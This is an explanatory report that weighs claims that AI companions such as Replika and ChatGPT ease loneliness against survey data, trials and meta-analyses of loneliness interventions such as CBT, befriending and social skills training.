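# AI Companions and Loneliness: How Their Claims Compare with the Evidence on Loneliness Interventions

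## Loneliness, AI companions and the claims to be tested

AI companions are chatbots that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known, and many people also seek company from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Several of the companies that make these chatbots present them as a remedy for loneliness. Psychologists and public health researchers have tried to reduce loneliness for decades through methods such as befriending schemes, group activities, psychotherapy and social skills training. Their trials provide a standard for judging the chatbots' effects.

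Loneliness is widespread, but estimates of how widespread vary. *AI Companionship I* (Shaqeel, 2025) cites a World Health Organization report that loneliness significantly affects the well-being of one person in six. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) cites American estimates of chronic loneliness that range from 30% to 60%. The estimates probably differ so much because researchers used very different thresholds for counting someone as lonely.

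### Loneliness and how researchers measure it

Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. De Freitas and colleagues follow the psychologists Daniel Perlman and Letitia Anne Peplau in defining it this way. Social isolation means having few contacts or relationships, whether or not this is distressing. A widower who is content to see his daughter once a week is isolated but not lonely. A student can be lonely in a crowded dormitory.

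The distinction between loneliness and isolation matters more for chatbots than for most other remedies. A befriending scheme can reduce both because it brings a new person into someone's life, whereas a chatbot by itself can change only how someone feels about the relationships they have. It could even reduce loneliness while increasing isolation, if a user felt better and therefore saw fewer people.

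The standard questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in 1978. The current version has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel left out?" and "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", which respondents answer with never (1 point), rarely (2), sometimes (3) or always (4). Positively worded questions are scored in reverse, so someone who always feels "that there are people you can talk to" gets 1 point. Totals range from 20 to 80, with higher scores indicating more loneliness. The word "lonely" does not appear in the questions, which helps with people who would rather not admit to being lonely. A three-question short form covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, with three possible answers each and totals from 3 to 9.

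Nobody wrote these items with chatbots in mind. A devoted Replika user might report no lack of companionship because Replika is always there, and still report having no people to talk to. Since loneliness is a feeling, there is a fair case for taking the first answer at face value. But because the two answers can differ, a change in the total score can hide a difference between the items. The three-item form, which includes the companionship question but not the ones about people to talk to, may also show a larger benefit from AI companions than the full scale would.

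Loneliness can also be momentary or lasting. Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels right now, and researchers usually measure it with a question or two, often on a sliding scale, just before and just after an event. Lasting loneliness is how lonely a person generally feels over weeks or months, and the "how often" wording of the UCLA items suits it better. Suppose someone rates their loneliness at 60 out of 100 before each evening's chat and at 50 after it, and is back at 60 the next evening. After a month, they have felt real relief thirty times, but their lasting loneliness has not changed. De Freitas and colleagues note that almost everyone is lonely from time to time, often without harm; the association with depression, anxiety and poor physical health concerns people who stay lonely, partly because of habits of thought such as expecting rejection.

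### Trials, control groups and effect sizes

Comparing users with non-users is the easiest way to study AI and loneliness, but it cannot show whether one causes the other. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The organisation suggests that heavy use may make children lonely, or that lonely children may turn to AI for company. Measuring the same people before and after they start using a chatbot does not establish cause either, because people tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, and many of them would feel somewhat better a month later anyway.

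A randomised trial avoids both difficulties. Researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. One group receives the intervention and a control group does not. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the intervention.

A trial's findings depend on what the comparison group did. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Comparing the warm versions with the cold ones isolates the effect of warmth, but not the effect of using a chatbot, because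 everyone in the comparison used one. To estimate the effect of regular use, the researchers ran a parallel trial in which another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

Most trials of loneliness interventions compare the programme with either a waitlist or an active control group. People on a waitlist carry on as before and get the intervention after the study ends. This shows whether the programme is better than waiting, but the measured benefit includes the effects of staff attention, having a reason to get dressed and expecting to improve. Some people on a waitlist may also put off helping themselves because they expect help later. An active control group spends a similar amount of time on another activity, such as journaling. This removes much of the effect of attention and expectation, so the same intervention will usually look weaker against an active control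 than against a waitlist. One experiment can include several comparisons. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, compared a chatbot session with doing nothing, watching YouTube videos and interacting with a person.

Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

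The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. A negative standardized mean difference (SMD) here means that the treated group was less lonely than the control group. If a trial using the 20-item UCLA scale ends with an average of 45 points in the treated group and 50 in the control group, and the standard deviation is 10 (a round figure for illustration), the SMD is (45 − 50) ÷ 10, or −0.50. The five-point difference equals moving one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely", on five of the twenty items.

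If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average treated person is then less lonely than about 69% of the control group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a randomly chosen treated person is less lonely than a randomly chosen control.

| SMD | Points on the 20-item scale, if the standard deviation is 10 | Share of controls lonelier than the average treated person | Chance that a random treated person is less lonely than a random control |
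|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 2 | 58% | 56% |
| −0.50 | 5 | 69% | 64% |
| −0.80 | 8 | 79% | 71% |

Researchers conventionally call these three values small, medium and large. Even at −0.80, the two groups overlap considerably, so many treated people remain lonelier than many controls.

A weakness of the SMD is that it depends on the spread of scores as well as on the change. If researchers admit only very lonely people to a trial, the scores will vary less. With a standard deviation of 7 instead of 10, the same five-point drop becomes an SMD of −0.71 rather than −0.50. The conversion also puts a sliding scale of momentary loneliness and the UCLA scale into the same unit, even though they measure different things.

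### AI companions and the people who use them

De Freitas and colleagues define AI companions as applications that provide "synthetic interaction partners" and distinguish them from customer service bots, voice assistants such as Siri and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. A companion app typically offers a character with a name and a personality. The character may message the user first, for instance to ask how they are feeling, and may act as a friend or a lover. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with it. De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2024 that Replika had 2.5 million active users, its competitor Chai had 4 million, and the Chinese service XiaoIce had 660 million total users.

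Both kinds of product run on language models, and the line between them is blurred in practice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often come to emotional support by accident. For example, a worker might ask an assistant for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is meant for, get a sympathetic reply and carry on from there. They put emotional support at roughly 3% of the very large number of interactions with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

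Survey estimates of how many people use AI for company range from 4% to 72%, probably mostly because the surveys word the question differently. *Americans and AI 2026*, a report from the polling organisation Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), counts adults who ever use chatbots for companionship and, separately, those who ever use them for emotional support or advice. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) covers people who have ever used any AI for companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) defines a "companion user" much more broadly, as anyone who has used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. For teenagers, the main sources are Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) and another Pew report, *How Teens Use and View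 AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | 1,437 US adults | Companionship, ever | 16% |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2025 | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Companionship; emotional support or advice | 4%; 10% |
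| Elon University, May 2026 | 4,031 US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months | 27% |
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers | "AI companions", ever | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers | Casual conversation; emotional support or advice | 16%; 12% |

The adult figures are closer than they look. In the detailed tables of the Elon survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 66% of companion users had used AI to entertain themselves and only 20% had used it when lonely. Companion users made up 27% of adult internet users, so about 5% of all adult internet users had used it when lonely, which is near Pew's 4%. More companion users (38%, or about 10% of adult internet users) agreed with the softer statement that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". AP-NORC's 16% is harder to reconcile with Pew's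 4%. Chatbot use was growing between the two polls, so a real decline is unlikely, and the higher figure may include many people who tried it once.

The 72% figure for teenagers needs the most caution. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large. Pew's figures of 16% and 12% are a safer guide to how many teenagers talk to AI casually or for support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share of young adults who get emotional support from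 AI is twice the share among all adults.

Most people who use AI for company use general-purpose assistants. Kirk and colleagues found that 68% of British adults who had used AI for company or support had used an assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product built for companionship. In the Elon survey, 54% of companion users mostly used ChatGPT and 1% mostly used Character.AI. Experiments with ChatGPT are therefore directly relevant to AI and loneliness, while findings about committed Replika users describe a small and unusual group of the people who use AI for company.

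### What the companies say

Replika's listing in Apple's app store has promised that the app is "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". De Freitas and colleagues hold that no current chatbot can feel concern or care, so in their view the claim that it cares is false. Researchers can still test whether the app makes users feel heard, meaning that users sense the other party listens, understands and cares, whether or not that sense is accurate. In an interview with the same researchers, Replika's chief executive and her investors went further, suggesting that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less lonely.

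Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, said on a podcast in 2023 that the technology would be very helpful to many people who are lonely or depressed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in spring 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen. He saw a role for AI in meeting that demand, but thought it would probably not replace in-person relationships.

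The public is less hopeful. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots do more to hurt these users than think they do more to help. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the figures as 39% and 19%. In *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (Verasight, 2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 10% said that chatbots had eased their own loneliness, 5% that chatbots had worsened it and 45% that nothing had changed; most of the rest had never used one. These are opinions, and people are poor judges of how they would have felt otherwise. Still, they suggest that any average effect across all users, most of whom use chatbots for other reasons, is likely to be modest.

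### Four claims and a rule for comparing them

"AI companions help with loneliness" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A conversation with an AI companion relieves loneliness. This is about momentary loneliness. The test is to measure it just before and just after a conversation, and to compare the change with that of people who spent the same time on something else.
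2. Regular use lowers lasting loneliness. Here researchers have to measure general loneliness after weeks or months, preferably with the UCLA scale and not straight after a chat, in people whom they assigned by chance to use the companion or to do without it.
3. The effect matches that of human contact. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that it does, for a single session. The comparison needs a group that gets human contact, and the kind of contact matters a great deal: typing to a stranger for a few minutes, a weekly call from a trained volunteer and an evening with an old friend are very different things to match.
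4. Human relationships do not suffer. The worry is displacement, the replacement of time or contact with people by time with AI. Asking users how lonely they feel does not address it. Researchers have to record whom people see, how often, and whom they turn to with a problem, and a short trial that finds no change may simply have been too short or too small to detect one.

One claim could be true even if another is false. A nightly chat could relieve someone's loneliness each time without lowering their general level of loneliness. Regular use could also make people less lonely in the long term even as they lose touch with their friends.

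This report treats results for chatbots and older interventions as comparable only if they concern the same kind of outcome, measured at a similar point and against a similar control group. Shaqeel shows how easily a reader can overlook this rule when moving from the finding that a companion relieved loneliness as well as a person did to the companion's possible role against the "loneliness epidemic". That finding comes from one session, whereas the epidemic consists of people who have been lonely for months or years, and the older trials usually tried to change how lonely such people are in general.

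Studies rarely match exactly, and their differences can bias comparisons between them. Measuring loneliness right after a conversation favours the chatbot or person involved, while using a waitlist as the control favours the intervention. An SMD of −0.20 for a chatbot against journaling, measured after a month, may therefore be a better result than an SMD of −0.50 for a group programme against a waitlist. A large drop in momentary loneliness after a chat cannot be ranked against either result.

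## How loneliness interventions are meant to work

Most loneliness passes without treatment, such as when someone settles into a new city or a partner comes home from a trip. Interventions are mainly for people whose loneliness lasts, and they differ because their designers have different ideas about what makes it last. For example, a lunch club should help if people stay lonely because they meet too few others, but it may only give them more occasions to feel rejected if they already expect rejection from the people they meet.

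### Why loneliness persists

The best-known account comes from John Cacioppo and Louise Hawkley, two psychologists at the University of Chicago. Their 2009 paper, *Perceived Social Isolation and Cognition*, describes loneliness as a signal that evolved, like physical pain, to make people repair their relationships, though in some people it starts a cycle instead.

1. Feeling isolated makes a person watch for signs of rejection or hostility, often without being aware of it.
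2. The person reads ambiguous events as threatening, and remembers the bad moments of an encounter better than the good ones.
3. Expecting more rejection, the person keeps away from others or treats them coldly.
4. Other people respond by keeping their distance. This seems to confirm the expectation, and the person feels lonelier.

In an invented example, Ruth moved to a new city for work eight months ago, and her colleagues go to lunch without asking her. She concludes that they don't want her there, so she eats at her desk with headphones on and gives short answers when anyone speaks to her. Her colleagues assume she likes to be left alone and stop trying. Her belief that nobody will invite her is now correct, partly because she acted on it.

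Some of the evidence for this account comes from experiments in which Cacioppo and his colleagues used hypnosis to make participants feel more or less lonely. Those who felt lonelier also felt shyer, more anxious and angrier, and thought less of their own social skills, although their social lives hadn't changed. So some of the traits that seem to cause loneliness can also result from it. However, an hour of induced loneliness may differ from years of real loneliness.

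In a diary study, 134 students answered questions nine times a day for a week about their mood and any conversation they were having. Lonelier students reported more negative conversations. A bad conversation predicted a worse mood later, and a bad mood predicted a worse conversation, as the cycle implies. The effect of bad conversations on bad moods also lasted longer than the effect of good conversations on good moods. But the students rated their own conversations, so the results don't show whether lonelier students had worse conversations or took a gloomier view of normal ones.

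The first step, watching for threats, has weaker support than the theory suggests. Cacioppo and Hawkley relied partly on a 2006 conference paper that used the emotional Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word as fast as they can. They answer more slowly if the word's meaning draws their attention. In the 2006 study, negative social words slowed lonely people more than other people. Restrepo, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information*, combined four samples with 414 people in total and found no link between loneliness and this slowing. A faulty test is unlikely to explain the result, because the usual Stroop effect appeared clearly in the three samples where the researchers could check for it. Results from other methods fit the theory better. In eye-tracking studies, for example, lonely adults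 looked at socially threatening images sooner. The doubt therefore concerns fast, automatic attention. Most treatments work on interpretations and behaviour, which come later in the cycle, and do not depend on this kind of attention.

Cacioppo and Hawkley write that lonely people withdraw, but also that they seek connection through nostalgia and television characters and are more inclined to see human qualities in pets and gadgets.

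### Changing maladaptive social cognition

*A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) sorts interventions into four strategies: changing maladaptive social cognition, teaching social skills, enhancing social support and increasing opportunities for contact. Maladaptive social cognition means habits of thought that keep a person lonely, such as expecting rejection. Cacioppo and Hawkley were on the research team, which used their theory to predict that changing these habits would work best.

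The usual method is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice automatic negative thoughts and treat them as hypotheses to test. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention* (Seewer, Skoko and colleagues, 2022) describes SOLUS-D, a German-language online programme with nine modules of about 50 minutes each, taken at roughly one a week. *The development of Cognitive Behavioural Therapy (CBT) for chronic loneliness in children* (Cawthorne, Käll and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for about twelve video sessions for lonely people aged 11 to 18. The therapist and client spend the first two sessions working out what keeps the client lonely, then choose modules to match.

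Floyd, Ray and Boumis (2025) give examples of these thoughts in *Cognitive Distortions Associated with Loneliness*. They asked 237 people from the loneliest quarter of a sample of 1,000 American adults how far they agreed with 31 statements. Participants agreed most with "essentializing" statements, which attribute loneliness to the kind of person one is, followed by "mindreading" ("I know other people think poorly of me") and "catastrophizing", the view that loneliness is the worst thing that can happen. Essentializing also had the strongest correlation with loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether the thought causes the loneliness or describes it. Someone who has been lonely for twenty years may reasonably conclude that they tend to be lonely.

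Suppose Ruth takes a course like SOLUS-D, with weekly written feedback from a coach. At the start she draws her own version of the cycle and begins a mood diary. In the fifth week she starts to record the thoughts that go with bad moments. Her entry for Tuesday lists the event (her colleagues left for lunch), the belief (they do not want her there) and the consequences (sadness, and another lunch at her desk). Until she wrote it down, Ruth had experienced the event and the belief as a single fact, that her colleagues had left her out. *Developing a brief telematic cognitive behavioral therapy* (Rossetti, Perlini and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-session course for socially isolated young adults that uses the same scheme.

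She then looks for evidence. Nobody has asked her to lunch for months, which supports her belief. But two colleagues did ask in her first weeks, and she declined both times because she was behind on work. Perhaps they think she prefers to eat alone. She cannot work out which explanation is right by thinking more, because both fit everything she has seen.

In the sixth week she plans what therapists call a behavioural experiment. She writes down a prediction that could prove wrong, which is that if she asks to join her colleagues for lunch, they will make an excuse or go quiet. She thinks this is 80% likely. She also decides to leave her headphones and phone behind. They make her feel safer, but if lunch went badly while she was looking at her phone, she would not know whether the phone was the reason. On Thursday she asks. One colleague says yes at once, another barely looks up, and they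 all spend half an hour talking about somebody's leaking roof.

Ruth writes the result next to her prediction and revises her belief. She now thinks some of her colleagues are happy to have her along, but she cannot tell about the rest. One lunch is weak evidence, since they may just have been polite, so she tries again and later suggests coffee to the friendlier one. The last modules help her plan further activities and deal with obstacles. If her colleagues had refused, she and her coach would have discussed whether a refusal on one busy day meant what she feared. Ruth also now asks her colleagues questions at lunch, and this change in behaviour may do as much for her loneliness as the new belief does.

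Some people need a smaller first step. *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy* describes therapists who invite colleagues into a video call so that a client can practise a short conversation or a work meeting.

CBT can fail when the negative thought is true. A housebound man whose friends have all died is right to think he has no friends left, and he may have nobody to test the thought with. If someone tests a belief at work and colleagues are unkind, the test strengthens the belief. CBT also takes effort, and Rossetti and colleagues warn that their course requires high motivation, which withdrawn people may lack. Seewer and colleagues discuss an online friendship programme for people aged 50 to 86 in which only 36% of participants completed all the modules.

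A course may reduce loneliness for a reason other than the one its designers had in mind. Seewer and colleagues point out that researchers know little about how loneliness interventions work, so their trial measures several possible causes at the start, after five weeks and after ten. For instance, participants read short descriptions of social events and rank four explanations of each, ranging from positive to very negative, by how likely they seem. If their explanations become less negative and this accounts for the fall in loneliness, the theory gains support. The trial also compares SOLUS-D with and without a coach, because a weekly message from someone who takes an interest could reduce loneliness by itself.

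### Teaching social skills

Social skills training is based on the assumption that lonely people have trouble with the practical side of socialising. Participants might practise starting a conversation, giving and receiving compliments, coping with silences or talking on the telephone. The trainer typically demonstrates a skill, participants try it in a role play, and the group comments. Cawthorne and colleagues include units for teenagers on conversation, teasing and bullying, disagreements, and dating. If the training works, other people respond more warmly and acquaintances are more likely to become friends.

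Social skills training acts on the same cycle as CBT, but on the behaviour rather than the expectation behind it. It suits people who never learned the skills better than those who have them but stop using them when they feel lonely or anxious. The hypnosis experiment suggests that loneliness can also make people underrate their own abilities. Practice may still give people who already have the skills more confidence.

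Training can also teach people to hide their natural behaviour to fit in, which is called "camouflaging". Researchers have studied camouflaging mainly in autistic people, and Cawthorne and colleagues have a separate module for it. Someone who camouflages well may become popular but stay lonely, because the person others like does not seem to be their real self. This may be why Cawthorne and colleagues fit the skills they teach to each teenager's values and goals.

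### Enhancing social support

Masi and colleagues counted an intervention as social support if it offered regular contact, care or companionship. Their examples include professional help for bereaved people and for older people who had lost their social networks when they moved. In a typical bereavement group, widowed people meet with a leader and talk about how they are managing. They get sympathy and practical advice from others in the same position, and the group replaces some of the companionship they have lost.

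Befriending is the simplest form of support. A charity matches a volunteer with a lonely person, often someone old or ill, and the volunteer visits or calls, usually once a week. They might drink tea and talk about the news and the grandchildren. The volunteer doesn't assign a diary or homework, or examine the person's thoughts. Masi and colleagues quote a description of befriending as a relationship "distinct from professional/client relationships".

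If Ruth had a befriender instead of a CBT coach, she would have company every week from the start, without risking anything at work. Her expectation of rejection might also weaken as someone kept coming back and seemed to enjoy it. But she could easily tell herself that the volunteer visits because the charity asked them to, and nothing in the arrangement prompts her to test her beliefs about her colleagues. CBT gives her little company for ten weeks but is meant to leave her better able to find it herself.

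Befriending suits people who cannot easily find company themselves, such as housebound people for whom CBT has little to offer. Its benefit may end when the volunteer moves away. A weekly visitor reduces isolation almost by definition, but Masi and colleagues reported in 2011 that studies of befriending had not yet measured its effect on loneliness.

### Increasing opportunities for contact

The fourth strategy brings people together and lets them form relationships on their own. Masi and colleagues describe a programme in cheap American hotels where older people lived in single rooms. Disability and fear of crime kept many of them indoors, so health workers offered blood pressure checks in the lobby. Residents who came down for the checks began to talk and gradually discovered common interests. Choirs, lunch clubs and online chat rooms work in the same way. A shared activity gives people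 something to talk about, and they see each other often enough to become familiar. They also do not have to describe themselves as lonely to take part.

Extra contact suits people who lack company for practical reasons. For those caught in the cycle Cacioppo and Hawkley describe, it could lead to more encounters that go badly. Someone who expects to be ignored at a lunch club may sit at the edge, leave early and remember mainly the neighbour who turned away. Masi and colleagues say that loneliness depends more on the quality of relationships than on their number, and suggest that both extra contact and social support may reduce isolation more than loneliness.

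### How later reviews divide the field

The four strategies overlap. Masi and colleagues summarise an earlier review that treats befriending as a way to increase opportunities for contact, but under their own definition it would count as social support. CBT courses often teach social skills, as SOLUS-D does, and a choir can become a support group.

Later reviewers have grouped interventions differently. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 280 studies, separates psychological interventions, social and emotional skills training, social support interventions and social network interventions. Duffner, Janssen and colleagues (2024), in *Facing the Next "Geriatric Giant"*, divide programmes for older people into those that promote contact, those that pass on knowledge and skills, and those that address social cognition. *Systematic review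 and meta-analysis of mechanistic loneliness interventions for older adults* (2025) includes categories for tolerating distress and accepting old age, neither of which requires a change in a person's relationships.

The term "psychological interventions" covers more than Masi and colleagues' category of social cognition. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* found ten theoretical approaches among 22 studies. Ten studies used CBT, four used mindfulness and three used reminiscence therapy, in which people recall and talk about their past. A good average result for psychological interventions is therefore not direct evidence that correcting negative thoughts reduces loneliness.

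### Self-disclosure, responsiveness and giving help

All four strategies can lead a lonely person to talk to someone. Whether a friendship follows depends largely on what the two people tell each other and how they respond. Telling another person something personal is called self-disclosure. Strangers usually start with small disclosures and take turns. One might admit to disliking their job, the other to looking for a new one, and the next time they meet they may talk about a divorce. Each disclosure carries some risk, and a disclosure in return shows trust and evens out the risk. Disclosing everything at once may scare the other person off, and they can't get to know someone who only asks questions.

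The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver argued in the 1980s that disclosure creates closeness only if the other person responds in a way that makes the speaker feel understood, accepted and cared for. This is close to what this report calls feeling heard. The process can start quickly. In an experiment that Arthur Aron and colleagues published in 1997, pairs of strangers took turns answering increasingly personal questions for 45 minutes, and afterwards they felt closer to each other than pairs who had made small talk. But the researchers measured closeness at the end of the session, and a friendship also needs time and further meetings.

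Chronic loneliness can interfere with both how much people disclose and how they interpret the response. Seewer and colleagues cite studies in which lonely people disclosed less about themselves and had more difficulty expressing emotions. A person who expects rejection has good reason to say little, and may take a distracted reply as proof that speaking up was a mistake. The SOLUS-D trial therefore tracks how comfortable participants are telling others about their distress.

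Friends also help each other, and giving help may matter as much as receiving it. Cacioppo and Hawkley think the cycle of loneliness gives people apparent evidence that they have little social value. Being useful to someone is direct evidence against this. In another programme that Masi and colleagues describe, isolated older people collected food together and gave it to people in need, and over time they formed informal support networks among themselves. Ordinary befriending gives clients less opportunity to help, because that is the volunteer's role. A volunteer can change that by asking for something the client can give, such as a recipe or advice about a difficult teenager.

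## What meta-analyses of loneliness interventions found

A meta-analysis averages the SMDs of many trials, giving more weight to those with more precise estimates. *Interventions to address feelings of loneliness*, a preprint, summarises 79 reviews and meta-analyses. The averages discussed here all favour the programmes, but they range from about −0.1 to −1.1. On the 20-item UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, this is a reduction of about one to eleven points.

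Some reviews print a benefit as a positive number. The figures below all use the minus sign for less loneliness.

### The largest synthesis

Mathias Lasgaard and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?*, in *American Psychologist* in 2026. They found 312 studies of programmes meant to reduce loneliness, 280 of which reported enough data to calculate an effect. In the 122 randomised trials, participants were less lonely than the control group within four weeks of the programme's end, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of −0.50 (95% interval −0.60 to −0.39). The 33 non-randomised studies that compared groups gave almost the same average, −0.51. The 118 studies with no control group gave −0.38, but that figure isn't comparable with the other two because it measures change in one group over time.

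*Hvilke interventioner kan mindske ensomhed?* (Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues, 2026), a Danish report on the randomised trials, breaks down the average. The trials had about 14,000 participants in total. Two thirds of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and more than half were published in 2020 or later.

| Trials | SMD just after the programme (95% interval) | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
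| **All** | −0.50 (−0.60 to −0.39) | 122 |
| **Strategy:** psychological | −0.59 (−0.77 to −0.41) | 48 |
| social network (more contact) | −0.46 (−0.72 to −0.20) | 22 |
| social and emotional skills | −0.42 (−0.64 to −0.20) | 24 |
| social support | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.16) | 36 |
| **Age:** 6–25 | −0.37 (−0.49 to −0.25) | 34 |
| 26–64 | −0.40 (−0.55 to −0.25) | 33 |
| 65 and over | −0.62 (−0.84 to −0.41) | 55 |
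| **Format:** group | −0.59 (−0.76 to −0.43) | 68 |
| one-to-one | −0.31 (−0.41 to −0.20) | 48 |
| **Delivery:** not digital | −0.60 (−0.75 to −0.46) | 78 |
| digital | −0.30 (−0.42 to −0.18) | 39 |
| **Led by:** professionals | −0.66 (−0.85 to −0.47) | 42 |
| non-professionals | −0.59 (−0.82 to −0.36) | 35 |
| nobody (self-administered) | −0.11 | 15 |
| **Length:** under 4 weeks | −0.34 (−0.49 to −0.18) | 38 |
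| 4–8 weeks | −0.67 (−0.89 to −0.44) | 35 |
| over 8 weeks | −0.47 (−0.65 to −0.29) | 44 |

Each trial randomly assigned who joined a programme, but programmes were not randomly assigned to be digital or to run in groups. Digital programmes are also more likely to be short and to have no leader, so the table cannot show which of these features matters. About a quarter of the programmes used more than one strategy, so they appear in more than one row. Only four trials tested a fifth strategy, teaching people about loneliness, and its interval ran from −2.44 to 0.59.

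Several of the differences are weakly supported. The age groups did not differ significantly. The gap between digital and other programmes was no longer significant when Lasgaard and colleagues removed extreme results, mostly because the figure for non-digital programmes fell. The gap between group and one-to-one formats has better support, and it also appeared among psychological programmes alone. Meeting other members may help regardless of what the programme teaches. The low figure for self-administered programmes fits this explanation, since those participants worked through an app or a course with nobody to talk to.

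Thirty-three trials measured loneliness one to six months after the programme ended, and their average effect was −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.26). Most of the 122 trials had no later measurement, so the drop from −0.50 does not measure how much the benefit fades. Trials that measured loneliness at both points are a better guide, and in several of them the effect barely changed. The effect of a reminiscence programme for men in a Taiwanese care home went from −1.00 to −0.96, and that of a course of CBT and social practice for older Israelis went from −0.47 to −0.42. Only a few studies followed people for a year or more, and Lasgaard and colleagues did not pool their results.

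They rated their confidence in both averages as low on GRADE, which grades evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A low grade means the true effect may well differ from the estimate. In 56% of the trials, it was unclear from the published account how researchers had assigned people to groups, and in 58% dropout was large, uneven or poorly explained. Participants also knew whether they were in the programme, which could bias their own reports of how they felt. However, results did not differ significantly between trials of high, moderate and low quality, so poor methods probably do not explain the whole effect.

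### How the estimate has changed since 2011

Six reviews published between 1984 and 2011 described studies of loneliness interventions without averaging their results. In 2011, Masi and colleagues pooled 50 studies in a meta-analysis: 20 randomised trials, 18 non-randomised comparisons and 12 single-group studies. The randomised trials had the smallest average effect of the three designs. Among these trials, programmes that addressed maladaptive social cognition reduced loneliness the most, as the researchers had predicted. However, the 20 trials covered four strategies, with only about five trials for each.

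The single-group studies in the same meta-analysis show that interventions classed under the same strategy can have very different results. Two of these studies tested interventions meant to change social cognition. The effect size was −1.46, an improvement, among 32 men in a Canadian prison, and 0.12, a slight and uncertain change for the worse, among 19 autistic children in Israeli schools.

The newer average has been steadier, moving by only 0.03 when the number of trials more than doubled. An earlier version of the Danish work, *Are loneliness interventions effective in reducing loneliness?* (Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues, 2022), covered 54 randomised trials. Its short-term average was −0.47, according to *Tackling social disconnection*, a 2024 review of reviews. In that earlier version, the nine high-quality trials averaged −0.43 and the 32 moderate-quality trials averaged −0.53,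 a small difference given their wide intervals.

### Why the averages differ so much

Other reviews report quite different estimates. Zeas-Sigüenza, Voldstad and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, pooled 16 randomised trials in healthy adults and found an effect of −0.65 (−1.26 to −0.05). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mechanistic loneliness interventions for older adults* covers 35 trials, and its pooled estimate from 25 studies is −1.11 (−2.19 to −0.03). *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* cites that figure alongside two others for older people, −0.25 for group programmes (Shekelle and colleagues) and −0.47 (Duffner and colleagues). *The effectiveness of interventions to prevent loneliness and social isolation*, an overview for older people living at home, reports −0.63, with an interval that includes zero.

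These reviews include some of the same trials, so when several of them agree, they may be counting the same evidence again. The trial of the Israeli course of CBT and social practice, for example, appears in reviews by Lasgaard and colleagues, Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues, and at least two other teams. One of those teams rated the trial's risk of bias as high, while Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues had only "some concerns".

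#### Who took part

Most trials admit people who are not lonely, and a programme can do little to reduce their loneliness. *Interventions Associated With Reduced Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults* (Hoang, King and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 trials, only seven of which required participants to be lonely. In the Danish report, trials with such a requirement had an average effect of −0.77, compared with −0.41 for the others. This difference was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed extreme results.

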